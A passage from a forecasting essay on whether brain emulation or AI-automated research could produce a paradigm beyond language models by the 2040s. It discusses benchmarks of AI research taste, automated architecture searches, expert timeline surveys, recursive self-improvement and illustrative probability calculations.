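They can already do this for small pieces. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million synapses and about 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the same resolution it would fill

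$$1.6\times10^{15}\times1.2\times10^{6}\approx 1.9\times10^{21}\text{ bytes}$$

or nearly two billion terabytes. Storage would get cheaper over 20 years, and AI already does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes.

Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but 40 years later nobody has fully emulated its behaviour. The images show which neurons connect, but give only indirect evidence of how strong each connection is, how the cells respond to chemical signals and how the connections change with learning.

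The fruit fly is more promising. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a simple simulation of its whole brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. Learning is the part that would matter for AI, but the simulation can't learn because its connections are fixed.

Public and charitable funders pay for most brain emulation research, and their budgets are tiny compared with spending on LLMs. For human brain emulation to have a real chance of leading in the 2040s, researchers would probably need to emulate a mouse by the early 2030s, well enough that it could learn a new maze as a living mouse does. They have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain. A partial success seems more likely to help AI indirectly. It could show how brains learn from so few examples, and engineers could then use that method in an ordinary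 neural network.

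## What happens to the forecast if AI does the research?

Brain-like algorithms, program search and emulation need a lot of research, and few people are doing it. If AI systems took over that work, they might develop ideas before 2040 that would have taken human researchers until 2070. But the same systems could also refine language models, where progress is easiest to measure.

### Two ways it could go

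Most unusual ideas fail, so more research makes finding a new design more likely. Suppose one in a thousand unusual ideas would lead to something better than today's models. Researchers who test 100 ideas have about a 10% chance of finding one that works, while AI agents that test 5,000 have a 99% chance.

AI can also make it easier to switch designs. A new architecture often needs new low-level software, which AI can help write. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Bun, a 500,000-line program that AI can translate into another programming language in under two weeks.

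On the other hand, automated researchers need a measurable score to optimize. A small gain on an existing model can show up within hours, but a new learning principle may look worse than the old one for years, as neural networks did. Agents that pursue the quickest measurable gain will therefore mostly refine existing methods. Large trials may also stay expensive even if AI can generate ideas at almost no cost, and some designs outperform others only at a large scale.

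### Choosing experiments

Research takes judgement as well as programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It used eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing the best training data from a large pool. The model under test only described experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for 40 hours.

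Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

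Models now reach a good answer far sooner than they used to, but the quality of their best answers has grown much more slowly. That quality has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. This slower trend is probably more relevant to inventing a successor to the language model.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the AI-designed submissions by originality. Most followed known recipes or combined known parts. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this isn't strong evidence that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip, with a clear score to improve, seems to encourage both people and AI to recombine known parts.

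Real research rarely comes with such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also didn't test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, and other evidence suggests models are weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

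*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete methods. A brilliant idea that no human had in 2026 would count as a miss, which limits what the test can show about new paradigms.

### Letting AI design the architecture

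Two research teams have used AI agents to look for better forms of the linear attention that hybrid models use. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that proposes a design, writes the code, trains a small model and uses the result to choose the next design. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a search by 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each briefed on a different scientific field.

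| | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human design to beat | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
| Designs tested in the search | 1,773 | 63 |
| Size of model in the search | 20 million parameters | 150 million |
| Size of model in the final test | 1.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion |
| Best gain in average accuracy | 0.97 points (14 tests) | 1.88 points (8 tests) |

Both searches produced real improvements without a person choosing the designs. For comparison, Mamba-2, a well-known human design, beat DeltaNet by only 0.34 points in ASI-Arch's final test.

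The gains are less impressive on closer inspection. About three-quarters of ASI-Arch's designs beat DeltaNet at the smallest size, so DeltaNet was not a hard baseline. The five finalists gained 0.77 points on average on the tests that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues did not include an ordinary transformer in the comparison.

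Astra's winning design improved the retrieval of facts hidden in a text by 4 points at 150 million parameters, but by only 0.4 points at 1.3 billion. Kimi K3 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these models, and nobody knows whether any of the gain would remain at that size.

Neither search was likely to find a new paradigm. The agents could change how a layer stores information, but every candidate was still trained by gradient descent to predict text. ASI-Arch's best designs mostly used familiar parts. An AI judge estimated that only 6.6% of the ideas in them were original, and that the rest came from published papers or the system's own earlier experiments.

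Some of the safeguards would also have thrown out a radical success. ASI-Arch discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means the model can see the tokens it is supposed to predict. Liu and colleagues rejected designs that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. Both rules are sensible, but the second would reject a good idea that ran slowly on today's chips.

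Researchers can broaden the search. Liu and colleagues found that without the briefings in different fields, their agents reached their best result on the 22nd of 80 attempts. With the briefings, the best design came on the 68th attempt and scored nearly twice as high on the team's combined measure. They ran each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends automated search from architecture to training data and training algorithms, which gives it more ways to depart from current methods.

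AlphaEvolve is a clearer example of how AI research can reinforce the existing design. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system, which is built on Gemini models, had sped up one of the operations used to train them by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. That made the design slightly harder to displace. Because AlphaEvolve relies on automatic tests, it can't work on a question such as what should replace next-token prediction.

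### When might AI take over?

Experts have been slow to expect rapid progress here. In LEAP's fourth survey wave, which covered AI's effect on AI research and development in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this score was five problems out of 15, so a few lucky solutions could have made a big difference.

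In the same wave, the median expert gave even odds that by the end of 2032, three companies with at most five full-time employees would each have reported a valuation of $10 billion or more. If that happens, a few people with AI agents might be able to pay for a large trial of an unfashionable design. The wave's published highlights don't include a forecast of AI's design.

The AI Futures Project expects research to be automated very soon. Its milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, which the forecasters want them to do.

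Their main evidence is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's internal models are improving. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The AI-driven part is then

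$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx 1.7$$

so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests put METR's estimate of 1.9 anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that growth in training computation couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Such a surprise might mean that AI is automating research much faster than expected, or that the estimate is too high. The group's forecasts also change a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines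 Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines what automated researchers would change. In early 2027, a fictional company's AI agents help develop models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, and a better way to train the next model on the results of long, compute-heavy reasoning. The company also updates its model's weights every day. These changes would all be evolutions of the language model. In one of the two endings, a later AI redesigns its successor to be more like well-engineered software than a tangle of artificial neurons, although it is still loosely a neural network. That might be a paradigm shift, and in the story it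 comes less than a year after the first changes.

The forecast's order of events is more believable than its dates. Automated researchers would probably start by improving the system they already have, and would replace its learning method only once they understood it better than people do.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

Recursive improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Genewein and colleagues explain that this could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the system improves. They expect frictions to slow the growth eventually, making the curve S-shaped, but nobody knows when. They also think a weaker form of recursive improvement has plausibly begun, because reasoning models already help produce training data for their successors.

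Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose AI gets 10% better, and this speeds up research enough to add another 6%, then 3.6% and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to 25%. If each gain led to another at least as large, progress would keep accelerating until something else stopped it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, AI now contributes a little under 60% of what is needed.

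Choosing better experiments could make up the difference, but only if people did little of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the loop would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if research were fully automated. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

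Sceptics argue that experiments will set the pace. If waiting for experiments takes up 70% of a project, and AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only

$$\frac{1}{0.7+0.3/100}\approx 1.4$$

times as fast. This is a good argument against expecting a hundredfold speed-up from faster programming. It is weaker if AI also needs fewer experiments. With the multiplier of 2.3 that Opus 5.5 achieved, the 70% shrinks to about 30%, and the project goes 3.3 times as fast. That multiplier comes from small problems on a single chip, and a company deciding whether to trust a new architecture would still want at least one very large training run.

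Discoveries also tend to get harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites their work but points out that progress can still speed up if more researchers work in parallel and share what they learn, both of which AI agents can do.

Institutions could also slow the change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on what the technology can do. A laboratory has to risk a large training run on an unproven design, safety teams have to learn how to test it, and customers have to trust it. These delays are a strong reason to doubt that a new paradigm will be in wide use by 2028, but they matter much less for 2045. If automated researchers found a better design in 2032 and institutions took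 ten years to adopt it, it would still lead for most of the 2040s.

### An illustrative calculation

A forecaster can combine these arguments by asking how likely a new paradigm is with automated research and without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new paradigm's chance of leading in the 2040s is 0.9 if AI automates research by 2039 and 0.6 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of automation by then,

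$$P(\text{new paradigm})=0.9p+0.6(1-p)$$

A 20% chance of automation gives 0.66 and a 90% chance gives 0.87.

The 20% is the chance of AGI by 2039 that the LEAP experts' forecasts imply (80% times 25%). It is only a stand-in for the chance of automated AI research, and probably too low, because LEAP's AGI has to master many occupations, while automating AI research requires mastering only one, in which developers have an unusually strong interest. The 90% suits someone who largely trusts the AI Futures Project but allows for delays or a deliberate slowdown.

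The 0.6 is roughly in line with the ages of today's methods. The transformer has a 70% to 85% chance of losing its lead by 2045, and next-token pretraining has about a 70% chance of being replaced. Both changes together would amount to a new paradigm. The chance of both would be 49% to 60% if they were independent, and it is higher because they are likely to happen together. But these estimates leave out the advantages that language models have in money, software and the ability to absorb rival ideas, so a figure below 0.6 is easy to defend. The 0.9 has no comparable basis. It depends on automated researchers using their freedom to replace the design, when they might only refine it.

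| Chance of a new paradigm with automation | Chance without it | Result if automation has a 20% chance | Result if automation has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

In the second row, automation makes a new paradigm *less* likely, because AI improves the language model faster than its rivals can catch up.

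Which input matters most depends on how likely automation is. If automation is 20% likely, lowering the chance without automation by 0.1 lowers the result by 0.08, while lowering the chance with automation by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.02. If automation is 90% likely, the same changes lower the result by 0.01 and 0.09, respectively. A forecaster who expects human researchers to stay in charge should therefore study the record of past designs and the strengths of language models. One who expects automation soon should focus on what automated researchers would choose to work on. The only direct evidence on that comes from small searches that people had limited to variations on a known design.
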